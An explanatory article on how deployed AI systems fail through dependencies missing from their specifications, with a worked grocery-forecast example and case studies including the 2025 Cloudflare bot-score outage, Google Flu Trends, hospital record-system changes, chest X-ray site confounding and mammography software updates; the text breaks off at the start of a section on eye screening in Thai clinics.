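# How AI deployments fail through dependencies nobody modeled as inputs

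## What is an unmodeled coupling?

An unmodeled coupling is a dependency that an AI system's designers missed when they wrote its specification. Besides the data its designers planned to give it, a deployed system depends on servers it shares with other programs, files that other teams write, and buildings and streets that change independently of it. Designers include some of these dependencies in the specification, and engineers often learn of the others only when the system fails.

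In an invented example, a grocery shop uses a machine learning model to forecast next week's sales and orders stock accordingly. The model reads each item's price from a file that the till exports every night. It has learned from two years of records that yogurt sells better at 1.99 than at 2.00. Then the till's maker ships an update that rounds exported prices to the nearest ten cents. Shoppers still pay 1.99, but the file now lists 2.00, so the model forecasts lower sales, the manager orders less yogurt, and the shelf is empty by Thursday. The till works as its maker intended, the model does the same arithmetic as before, and no error message appears.

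A *coupling* is a path by which a change in one system alters the behavior of another. Here it runs from the till's rounding rule to the shop's orders. A *specified input* is something the designers listed as information the AI system receives and tested it against. Price was a specified input and the rounding rule was not. Price is also a *feature*, one measured trait that a machine learning model uses to make a prediction, and the nightly file is an *upstream feed*, a data source or process, often run by another team or body, whose output the model consumes. An *unmodeled coupling* affects the AI system but is absent from its specification, tests and safety analysis. A failure belongs to this kind if it meets three conditions:

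1. Some outside system affected what the AI system did.
2. The path of that influence was missing from the specification, the tests and the safety analysis.
3. The failure does not require a faulty model. Under the conditions its designers tested, the same model works.

Perhaps a better model would have coped with one cent, which is an objection to the last condition. A brittle model and an unmodeled coupling can easily occur together, but an investigator who looks only at the model will miss a lot. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system built on language models, in which error logs and stale alerts leaked into the models' input. The models wrote them up as plausible news and advice. Wu found that in all four such incidents the model behaved as training had shaped it to, and the fault lay in the surrounding system that delivered the polluted text.

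### Shifts, bugs and attacks

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it meets in use. The yogurt case involves one, since the old records were full of prices ending in 99 and the new file has none. An unmodeled coupling caused that shift, but either can occur without the other. A record heat wave shifts the shop's data even if the designers listed temperature as an input and knew it could rise. An unmodeled coupling to a crowded server can delay the forecast past the wholesaler's deadline even when every input looks the same as it did last month.

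An ordinary bug is code that doesn't do what its programmers intended. The rounding code has no bug. But a bug's effects can spread through an unmodeled coupling, as they did in the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, which began with a change to database permissions. An engineer can fix the bug but leave the coupling in place, so the next bug can spread the same way.

A deliberate attack requires someone who wants the failure, but it may follow the same path as an accident. Anyone who learned of the rounding effect could tamper with the price file to empty a rival's shelves. Intent changes the odds, because an attacker searches for couplings that a software update would trigger only by chance.

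### Connections nobody designed

The idea predates the widespread use of machine learning in industry. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, then wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984, later edition 1999). The book describes how a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The scrape opened a tank where it met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked through the packing around a shaft into the engine room. There it evaporated, and a spark ignited the gas. Nobody had designed a link between the cargo and the engine, but they were close enough together for a leak to connect them.

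Perrow calls such links complex interactions, and a system's tendency to produce them *interactive complexity*. He uses *tight coupling* to describe a process that runs fast and in a fixed order, with little slack and no easy way to pause it or isolate a failed part. A system can have one property without the other, as Perrow explains in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow calls their accidents "normal" because he thinks they are inevitable, though rare.

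Perrow uses "coupling" for a matter of degree, how quickly and unstoppably trouble spreads, while a coupling as defined above is a path along which trouble may move slowly. The shop's coupling is loose in Perrow's sense, since the manager could glance at the shelf on Tuesday and phone in an extra order. It would be much tighter if the forecast fed the wholesaler's computer directly, with one deadline a night.

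Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his pessimism. They object that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when designers can also remove a hazard or cut a connection. They add that designers don't need to foresee every cause. A shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink. The shipbuilder still has to think of sinking, so designers must list losses instead of causes, but that list is much shorter. Dulac, Marais and Leveson also point out that Perrow concentrates on accidents that begin with failed parts, while parts that all work can still interact unsafely. The yogurt example supports this point, as does STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method that Leveson developed.

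The two camps agree that redundancy protects against independent failures but does little against a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail together because they share a dependency. Suppose the shop buys a second forecasting model from another vendor as a check on the first. Both models read the till's file and forecast fewer yogurts, and their agreement reassures the manager. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger example, in which badly formatted updates to a popular security scanner stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Extra safety equipment can even create the problem. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

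### Data dependencies in machine learning

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes unmodeled coupling in machine learning, drawing on experience at Google. Compilers can trace a program's code dependencies, but comparable tools for data were far less common, so engineers could build long chains of data dependencies without noticing.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes the *unstable data dependency*, an input whose behavior changes over time, often because a different team owns it. Even correcting an input can do damage. If a signal has been miscalibrated for years, the model has probably been fitted to the miscalibration, and its predictions go wrong when someone quietly repairs the signal. In another example, a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as model features.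 A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on those numbers for some products.

Unmodeled couplings can also form through a model's output. *Undeclared consumers* are people or programs that use this output without telling the model's owners. If the shop's assistant manager builds a staffing spreadsheet on the sales forecast, an improvement to the forecast can leave Saturday short of cashiers. The model's owners have no reason to check because they do not know the spreadsheet exists.

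Sculley and colleagues draw on experience, not incident counts, so their paper establishes that such couplings occur but gives little evidence of how often. Engineers still encounter them. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists changes at the source, including changes in what a field means, among six recurring classes of pipeline failure. It also reports that the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause.

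The best-known line in the Google paper is its principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Taken literally it is too strong, and a model with two features is enough to show where it holds. Let the shop predict extra sales, over and above an ordinary day, from the discount in dollars and from whether a flyer went out (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose the true relation is:

extra sales = 10 × discount + 5 × flyer

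The shop prints flyers only for some of its discounts. Its records cover three kinds of day: no discount and no flyer (0 extra sales), a one-dollar discount alone (10), and a one-dollar discount with a flyer (15). Least squares, the method that picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, exactly recovers the 10 extra sales per dollar of discount and the 5 from a flyer. Then a till update starts exporting discounts in cents, so a one-dollar discount appears as 100 instead of 1.

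| Units in the training records | Units in use | Weight on discount | Weight on flyer | Forecast, discount only (truth: 10) | Forecast, discount and flyer (truth: 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Dollars | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Dollars | Cents | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Cents | Cents | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| An equal mix of both | Cents | 0.068 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 18.4 |

If nobody retrains the model, it forecasts a thousand extra yogurts and someone notices the error. If the shop retrains it only on clean records in cents, the discount's weight shrinks a hundredfold, the flyer's weight stays at 5, and the forecasts are right again. But if the shop retrains it on a mix of records from before and after the update, both weights come out wrong, although nothing happened to the flyer data. A discount weight near 0.1 suits the records in cents but leaves nearly all the sales in the dollar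 records unexplained, and on flyer days least squares can close part of that gap by raising the flyer's weight. The owner then prints more flyers, believing that a flyer sells about twelve extra yogurts when it really sells five.

This spillover needs mixed records and features that occur together. Sculley and colleagues write only that the other weights "may" change, which is right.

### When the output looks normal

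In that example, retraining on mixed records also replaced an obviously suspect forecast of 1,000 with forecasts of 6.8 and 18.4 that no manager would question. The result is a *silent failure*, in which the system keeps producing output that looks normal but is wrong.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in services that run language models from several providers, sorts failures by whether monitoring can catch them. A loud failure raises an error and alerts an engineer. A silent failure returns a success code and passes every health check, even though the service has dropped part of a conversation or switched to a cheaper model. Silent failures rarely appear in issue trackers and incident reports because nothing prompts anyone to report them, so counts of documented incidents overrepresent loud failures.

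Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in an assistant system with 4,286 unit tests. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. In one incident, a component looked for a registry file in three places, but the production system kept it somewhere else, so the component fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. The tests kept passing because the people who wrote them had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption. Wu studied a single system, whose operators classified the incidents themselves, and included only incidents with a silent phase, so we cannot use these numbers to estimate what share of all failures are silent. But the registry incident does show why more tests may not help, because people base tests on the same assumptions as the specification.

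Monitoring a performance score can miss changes in a model's output. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case from a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing the mix of predictions with the mix of real outcomes. They find this surprisingly useful for detecting changes in the world, but concede that a model that ignores its inputs and predicts the average rate of each outcome would pass this check.

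### Who knew?

A coupling can go unmodeled because nobody knew about it, because only another team knew, or because the designers knew about it and judged it harmless.

Perrow built his theory of normal accidents to explain accidents nobody could have foreseen. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but unexpected interactions cause an accident anyway. Perrow doesn't count the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster as a normal accident because the utility eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

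Three Mile Island, his main example, is harder to classify than that definition suggests. Perrow's article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) recounts that in September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, misled by a rising pressure reading, cut back the emergency cooling water too soon. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo passed between departments for months until a manager, stopped at the water cooler, said something to the effect that there was no problem. In March 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this "structural secrecy", because division of labor and reporting lines keep information from the people who could act on it. The yogurt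 case is another example, since the till's maker already knew about the rounding.

The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, is the standard example of a known danger that people came to accept. Engineers had documented erosion of the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return counted as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A shop manager who reads the till's release notes and decides that one cent cannot matter makes the same kind of judgment on a smaller scale, and would usually be right.

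Researchers disagree about how many couplings are unknown to everyone. Kroll and colleagues hold that the risks behind the famous disasters were well known beforehand, and that organizations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Perrow's article contains the best answer. American utilities were sending the nuclear regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, but the regulator had no reasonable system for analyzing them, and people could tell which warnings had mattered only after the accident. With so many warnings on record, investigators of a famous disaster will nearly always find someone who knew something about the risk.

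Still, the distinction affects what a safety team should do. A phone call to the till's maker would have uncovered the rounding rule. A coupling that someone once judged harmless needs a second look whenever the model or its surroundings change. Only a coupling that nobody knows about requires a method for finding new ones. A hazard analysis that mostly gets people to talk to each other may prevent many accidents without discovering anything new.

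## How do upstream data feeds break a deployed model?

An upstream feed can break a model even when the people who change the feed are improving their own system. One example is the November 18, 2025 outage at Cloudflare, whose network relays requests between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. For about three hours, much of that traffic failed, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day, calling the outage its worst since 2019.

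### A permission change at 11:05

Cloudflare runs a machine learning model that gives every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or an automated program sent it. Customers use the scores to decide which requests to allow. The model's list of features comes from a file, which a database query rebuilds every five minutes so that Cloudflare can react when bot operators change tactics. Cloudflare sends each new file to every machine on its network.

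The database uses ClickHouse, which splits large tables across many machines. A user queries a combined table in a database named "default", and ClickHouse collects the rows from underlying tables in a database named "r0". Until that day, the collecting queries ran under one shared account. Engineers wanted them to run under each user's own account, so that one user's bad query could not affect everyone else. Users already had implicit access to the underlying tables. At 11:05 UTC, engineers made that access explicit, and the underlying tables began to appear whenever a user asked which columns existed.

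The program that builds the feature file queried the name and type of every column in a table of request features, but did not specify a database. For a table with three columns, the query would previously have returned A, B, C. Now it returned A, A, B, B, C, C, with one copy from each database. The result was accurate, but whoever wrote the query had assumed it would only ever return columns from the "default" database.

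The *proxy*, the program that handles each request, reserves memory for the features in advance and accepts at most 200. The model used about 60, well below the limit. Cloudflare doesn't fully explain how the new file exceeded it. The post-mortem describes the file as having doubled in size and the query's rows as having more than doubled, but twice 60 is only 120. Either the rows more than tripled, or the file normally held more entries than the model used. The limit check returned an error, the surrounding code didn't handle it, and the proxy crashed.

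### Why it looked like an attack

The network failed, recovered, and failed again because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part.

If the query lands on a random part of the cluster each time, and a share *p* of the cluster has the update, each new file is bad with probability *p*. The chance that the network switches between working and failing at any refresh is then 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when a tenth of the cluster has the update, 50% when half does, and zero once all of it does. Cloudflare's engineers saw the same progression, with the network fluctuating for a while and then settling into steady failure.

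Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack because the system kept recovering every few minutes, which is unusual for an internal fault. Attackers had recently used hijacked machines to launch a series of very large floods of traffic, and some engineers feared this was another. Then Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs entirely outside Cloudflare's infrastructure. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to suspect that an attacker was targeting both.

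An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customer traffic. Staff then spent an hour and a half working on a storage service that was failing only because it relied on the proxy. By 13:37, about two hours after detection, they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an older, good file had reached the whole network.

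Other links between Cloudflare's systems made the outage worse. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach the dashboard where they change their settings, because the login page relied on Cloudflare's own bot check, which had also failed. The company's debugging software also used so much processor time adding details to each error that it slowed the network further.

### A crash and a score of zero

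Cloudflare happened to be moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one during the outage. Both versions received the same bad file, but one failed visibly and the other silently.

The new proxy crashed and returned error pages. The old one kept passing traffic but stopped computing bot scores correctly and gave every request a score of zero. Cloudflare's customer documentation page *Bot scores* defines a scale from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). A zero means the score wasn't computed, and Cloudflare warns customers that it doesn't mean a request is safe.

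The effect of a zero score depends on how the customer wrote the rule. A rule that blocks every score below 30 will block everyone, while one that blocks scores from 1 to 29 will let all the bots in. Cloudflare mentions only the first effect, saying that customers with bot-blocking rules would have seen many false positives (people mistaken for bots). Customers whose rules ignored the score saw no effect.

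The crash did more damage that day, and at 13:05 engineers switched two services back to the old proxy because the effects there were milder. But the crash also produced a flood of errors that nobody could overlook. If every customer had still been on the old proxy, the first sign of trouble might have been complaints from shops whose visitors couldn't get in, and a customer with the second kind of rule might have received no complaints at all. A careful customer could at least have checked for the zero, which was a documented code, but a wrong score of 45 would have given no such clue.

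During the same outage, Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost a feed that rates the reputation of internet addresses. Mail kept arriving, but the filter detected spam less accurately, and some checks for newly registered domains stopped working. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

### What Cloudflare changed

On December 5, 2025, a second configuration change, this time to a security tool, spread across the network within seconds and cut off 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published two weeks later, describes two safeguards that could have limited the harm from the November file. The code that read the file could have fallen back on validated defaults. If that failed and the bot module broke, the proxy could still have let traffic through with a passable classification.

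Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, and the system reverses them automatically if health measurements get worse. If a machine can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, or lets the traffic through if it has none. A new engineering rule requires every service to check that its upstream dependencies "are in an expected state" before processing, and AI code reviewers flag violations. Cloudflare says that, with such rules in force, reviewers would have rejected the faulty code before release.

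That is probably true of this file, since a program that handled the error would not have crashed. But the rule works as a general defense only if somebody knows what state to expect, and whoever wrote the original query wrongly expected only one database to appear in the result.

Keeping the old file can also hide a failure. Cloudflare refreshes the features every few minutes because bot operators adapt quickly, so a machine stuck on last week's file will look healthy while it misses more and more bots. A slightly outdated bot filter still does Cloudflare far less harm than a dead website, but engineers need an alarm based on the file's age. Staged rollout can also miss silent failures, because it catches only what the health measurements cover. Those certainly include error pages, but staged rollout would catch bot scores of zero across the network only if someone was monitoring the scores.

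Cloudflare's own description of the trigger has also shifted, from a change to database permissions in November 2025 to a failed rollout of the bot-detection classifier in May 2026. Both descriptions are defensible, but someone compiling AI incidents would blame the model if they relied on the second, and might not count the outage as an AI incident if they relied on the first.

### Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

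Google Flu Trends is an older case, in which a feed may have changed without any file looking different. It estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles the official figure from clinic reports, and Google aimed to estimate it about two weeks before the CDC published it.

Google's engineers started with about 50 million search terms and kept the few dozen whose weekly popularity had best tracked the CDC's figures. They added up those terms' share of all searches and fitted a line to the total. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, write the model in essentially this form:

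logit(flu rate) = β + *w* × logit(combined share of the chosen searches)

Here logit(*a*) = log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and β and *w* are numbers fitted to past seasons. For small shares the logit is close to an ordinary logarithm, so if *w* is near 1, a 25% rise in the combined share raises the estimate by about 25%. The combined share is the model's only input, so if one term accounts for a quarter of it and searches for that term double, the estimate rises by about a quarter, even if no more people are ill.

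From its launch until the 2012–13 season, Google Flu Trends was off by 0.30 percentage points on average. Then, for the week starting January 13, 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%. In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google attributed the overestimate to news coverage, which had led worried people who weren't ill to search for the flu. The engineers had known that news could affect the model since its launch in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of its search terms as an example and searches for that term immediately rose. They had built detectors to remove such spikes, which usually last three to seven days, but had not designed them for a surge that lasted all winter.

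Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, found this explanation weak because they doubted that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when the model had done relatively well. They also showed that the overestimates began earlier. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was already about 65% too high, but flu was rare that winter, so the gap in percentage points looked small. Between August 2011 and September 2013 the service overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

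"The Parable of Google Flu" identifies changes to Google's search engine as a likely cause of Google Flu Trends' errors. Google announced in June 2011 that it would suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as fever or cough would return possible diagnoses. A person with a cold might type "cough", see a suggestion about flu remedies and click on it. The logs would then contain a flu search that the person would not have made a year earlier. The engineers who improved the search page would have had no reason to think about the flu model, even though Google ran both.

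Lazer told the *Guardian* in *Google Flu Trends is no longer good at predicting flu, scientists find* (2014) that a change to Google's search had probably increased searches for flu cures, but added, "we don't know that for sure." If it did, this would be a clear example of a dependency nobody modeled as an input. Nobody outside Google could confirm it, because Google never disclosed the search terms Flu Trends used or their weights.

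Lampos and colleagues, who included members of the Flu Trends team, had access to the search data and attributed more of the error to the model. They rebuilt it and examined 21 weeks of overestimates, from December 2011 to April 2012. The most influential term was "rsv", a different respiratory virus, which accounted for 24.5% of the signal on average. "Flu symptoms" accounted for 17.5%, and a prescription cough medicine was third. A better method for choosing and weighting terms gave no weight to any of the old model's top five.

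This finding is compatible with the one from Lazer and colleagues, because it identifies which searches inflated the estimate but not why people made them. The reason could have been an outbreak of another virus, the news, or a suggestion on the search page. Copeland and colleagues also report a test that suggests the model was partly at fault. When they refitted the model on records through 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removes about two fifths of the error. But the newer records would also reflect any change in how people searched, so refitting would help under either explanation. The model was fragile, and an upstream change is plausible but unproven.

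Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that critics had judged the service too harshly. Officials have to act on the CDC's first figures each week, which are themselves incomplete because some clinics report late. Excluding 2012–13, Kandula and Shaman found that the service's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. In 2012–13, the service's worst season, its error was about 33 times that of the CDC's first figures, so their defense doesn't hold for that season.

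Their more useful result was a second model that adjusted Google's estimate using the previous three weeks of official data, which cut the mean squared error for 2012–13 from 5.75 to 0.62. The correction works without a theory of what went wrong because Google's errors persisted from week to week, so last week's error predicted this week's well. Google revised its own model in 2013, but Lazer and colleagues found that it still overestimated flu in 23 of the next 31 weeks. The public service ended in 2015.

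### A new record system in a Boston hospital

Researchers can measure the effect of an upstream change more cleanly when they know its date and have records from before and after it. In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced CareVue, the record system in its intensive care units, with MetaVision. The hospital's records from 2001 to 2012 form MIMIC-III, a public dataset that many medical AI researchers use. The public version disguises the dates to protect patients, so most researchers trained and tested their models on a random mixture of years.

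In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real years of 21,877 intensive care stays. They trained models to predict from the first 24 hours of data whether the patient would die in the unit. For each test year from 2003 onward, they trained the models on all earlier years, as a hospital might if it retrained annually.

The two record systems used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. A model trained before the switch relied on item 211 for signs of danger. After the switch, that column was empty for every patient, and heart rates were recorded in a column that had always been empty in the model's training data.

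Nestor and colleagues scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They repeated the test after clinical experts grouped the 181 raw codes into 68 medical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed a single column. The table shows the largest drop in each model's score from the first test year to any later year.

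| Model | Largest fall in AUROC, raw codes | Largest fall in AUROC, grouped by concept |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network built for missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A fall of 0.29 is more than half the 0.5 that separates a perfect score from guessing. Even with annual retraining, most of the models using raw codes did not recover quickly, and only GRU-D began to improve after about two years of new records. One likely reason is that most of the training data still came from old records with the old codes, much as the grocery shop's mixed records confused its sales model.

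Mixing the years at random had concealed the problem, because the training data then contained both sets of codes. On raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 when tested this way but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year. With the codes grouped by concept, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

These tests were retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the predictions. In a working hospital, staff would have known about a new record system and might have switched the model off or translated the codes beforehand. The experts who grouped the codes had both lists, but a designer in 2005 could not have included item 220045. The smaller falls in the right-hand column therefore show what a hospital could achieve if the people installing the record system talked to the people running the model. Nestor and colleagues also tried grouping codes automatically from their written descriptions, which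 helped some models but not the random forest or the LSTM.

### What a schema check can see

A *schema* lists a file's fields and the type of value each one holds. A strict schema may also specify permitted ranges, which values must be unique, and the number of rows. A program can check every new file against the schema before a model reads it.

Such a check would have caught the hospital's change on the first day if it looked for empty columns. A check of types alone would have passed Cloudflare's file, because every row contained a valid feature name and type, but a check for duplicates would have rejected it. A customer who accepted only scores from 1 to 99 would have caught the old proxy's zeros, but zero is a legitimate value for requests that the bot system never evaluates, so a sensible schema might well allow it.

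The hospital's records also changed in a subtler way in 2004, four years before the new system arrived, when staff suddenly began recording one measure of blood pressure more often under the same code. The models received each value along with a marker showing whether anyone had taken the measurement in that hour. If nurses had previously taken extra readings mainly when a patient worried them, the marker would have been a warning sign, and a much weaker one once frequent readings became routine. A schema check would not catch this change, because the field still held the same kind of value.

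The change that Lazer and colleagues suspected at Google would also have passed. Each search term's share of traffic was still a number between 0 and 1, and the terms were spelled as before, but people may have had different reasons for typing them. The rounded yogurt price passes too, because 2.00 is a valid price. Data validation software can also compare new values with the usual pattern, but a surge in flu searches looks the same whether it was caused by the flu or a redesigned search page.

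To tell these apart, an engineer needs information from outside the file, either an independent measurement of the same thing or a message from whoever runs the feed. Google had an independent measurement in the CDC's weekly flu figures. Even so, the service had been overestimating flu since August 2011, and the problem became widely known only in early 2013, when its estimate was more than twice the CDC's.

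## How do a sensor's surroundings mislead a model?

A sensor's reading depends on more than the thing it measures. A photograph of a patient's retina also depends on the camera, the light in the room and the nurse who took the picture. The file stores only the combined result, so a model trained on such photographs can learn to rely on any of these influences. When someone later replaces the camera or opens the blinds, the model's output can change even though the patients' eyes are the same.

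### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In an early demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for an outside test. The study used stored images, so no patient's treatment depended on it.

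The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. The combined score was higher because the model could also tell the hospitals apart. On images from Indiana it scored 0.815, slightly above its score within either original hospital, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't show that it became worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

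That helped because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai patient one risk score and every NIH patient a lower one. In the test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. With only two scores, and ties counted as half, the rule's AUROC is the average of those two shares, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861.

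A network can follow this rule only if it can recognize the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do that, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image led the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

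They then varied the pneumonia rate in each of the two hospital systems while keeping the overall rate at 5%. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each system.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, new images from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
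| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, the model did better in the internal test but tended to do worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 patients' images there showed pneumonia, but the balanced training set gave the best result in Indiana and the worst in the internal test.

Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department used portable scanners from Fujifilm and its wards used Konica Minolta, and a network correctly identified which of the two departments each of 6,254 test images came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the brand of scanner was correlated with the disease. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed, which the researchers discovered only by looking through the images.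 If the hospital had later swapped the scanners, a model that relied on the brand could have raised or lowered patients' risk scores for no medical reason.

More recent work has found similar signatures in microscope slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models that researchers adapt to tasks such as classifying cancers. Their internal representations predicted which medical center a slide came from more accurately than they predicted the type of cancer. When a classifier built on them made a mistake, the cause was often a slide of a different class from the same center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 models that found none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to do better, but even standardizing the stain colors and correcting the representations for each center did not eliminate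 the loss of accuracy. Besides staining, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocols as sources of the signature.

### A software update in breast screening

A mammography machine processes each X-ray before anyone sees it, adjusting contrast and sharpness to suit radiologists. AI developers generally train on these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. An update to the machine's software can therefore change the images that another company's AI system receives.

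*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an earlier retrospective study by de Vries and colleagues. After an update to Hologic machines, an AI system began recalling about four times as many women for further tests. The update had changed the sharpness of the images in a way that a person could hardly see. Once the researchers adjusted the AI's threshold, the recall rate returned to normal.

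Mackenzie and colleagues identify the update as version 1.10.0.412. They list its changes as a higher X-ray dose for small breasts, an optional adjustment to the white line at the edge of the skin, and optional masking of implants. They don't list sharpness, and they warn that manufacturers' notes are not always comprehensive, so a hospital physicist who read the notes carefully could still have missed the change that mattered.

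Their audit also shows how often such differences could arise. The 498 British machines tested between January 2023 and February 2024 included seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard dose and others 150%. The audit covered settings, not AI performance, so it doesn't show how many of these differences are harmful.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant et al., 2026) measured how the mammography machine affects one commercial AI system. The study ran the system on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used three brands of machine. The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold for the whole program was 23. The table compares that threshold with a separate threshold for each machine. "Missed" counts the cancers that radiologists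 had found in screening but the AI did not flag.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Missed, shared threshold | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Missed, own threshold | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

With a shared threshold, the AI missed more than a third of the cancers photographed on the Philips machine. With a lower threshold, it still missed about a quarter, and that figure is probably optimistic because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test them. An executive at the AI's maker told them that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain its weakness on Philips images. One screening site replaced its machine during the study period. If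 it had been using the AI with a fixed threshold, the share of women flagged could have changed severalfold as soon as the new machine came into use.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 National Health Service sites, where it processed 9,266 cases during live screening without affecting anyone's care. The incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. Such a difference can come from the machines, the women screened, or both.

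### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In an older field case, the room affected the results of Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists, and a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read an eye photograph. Google's system could read one in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory.

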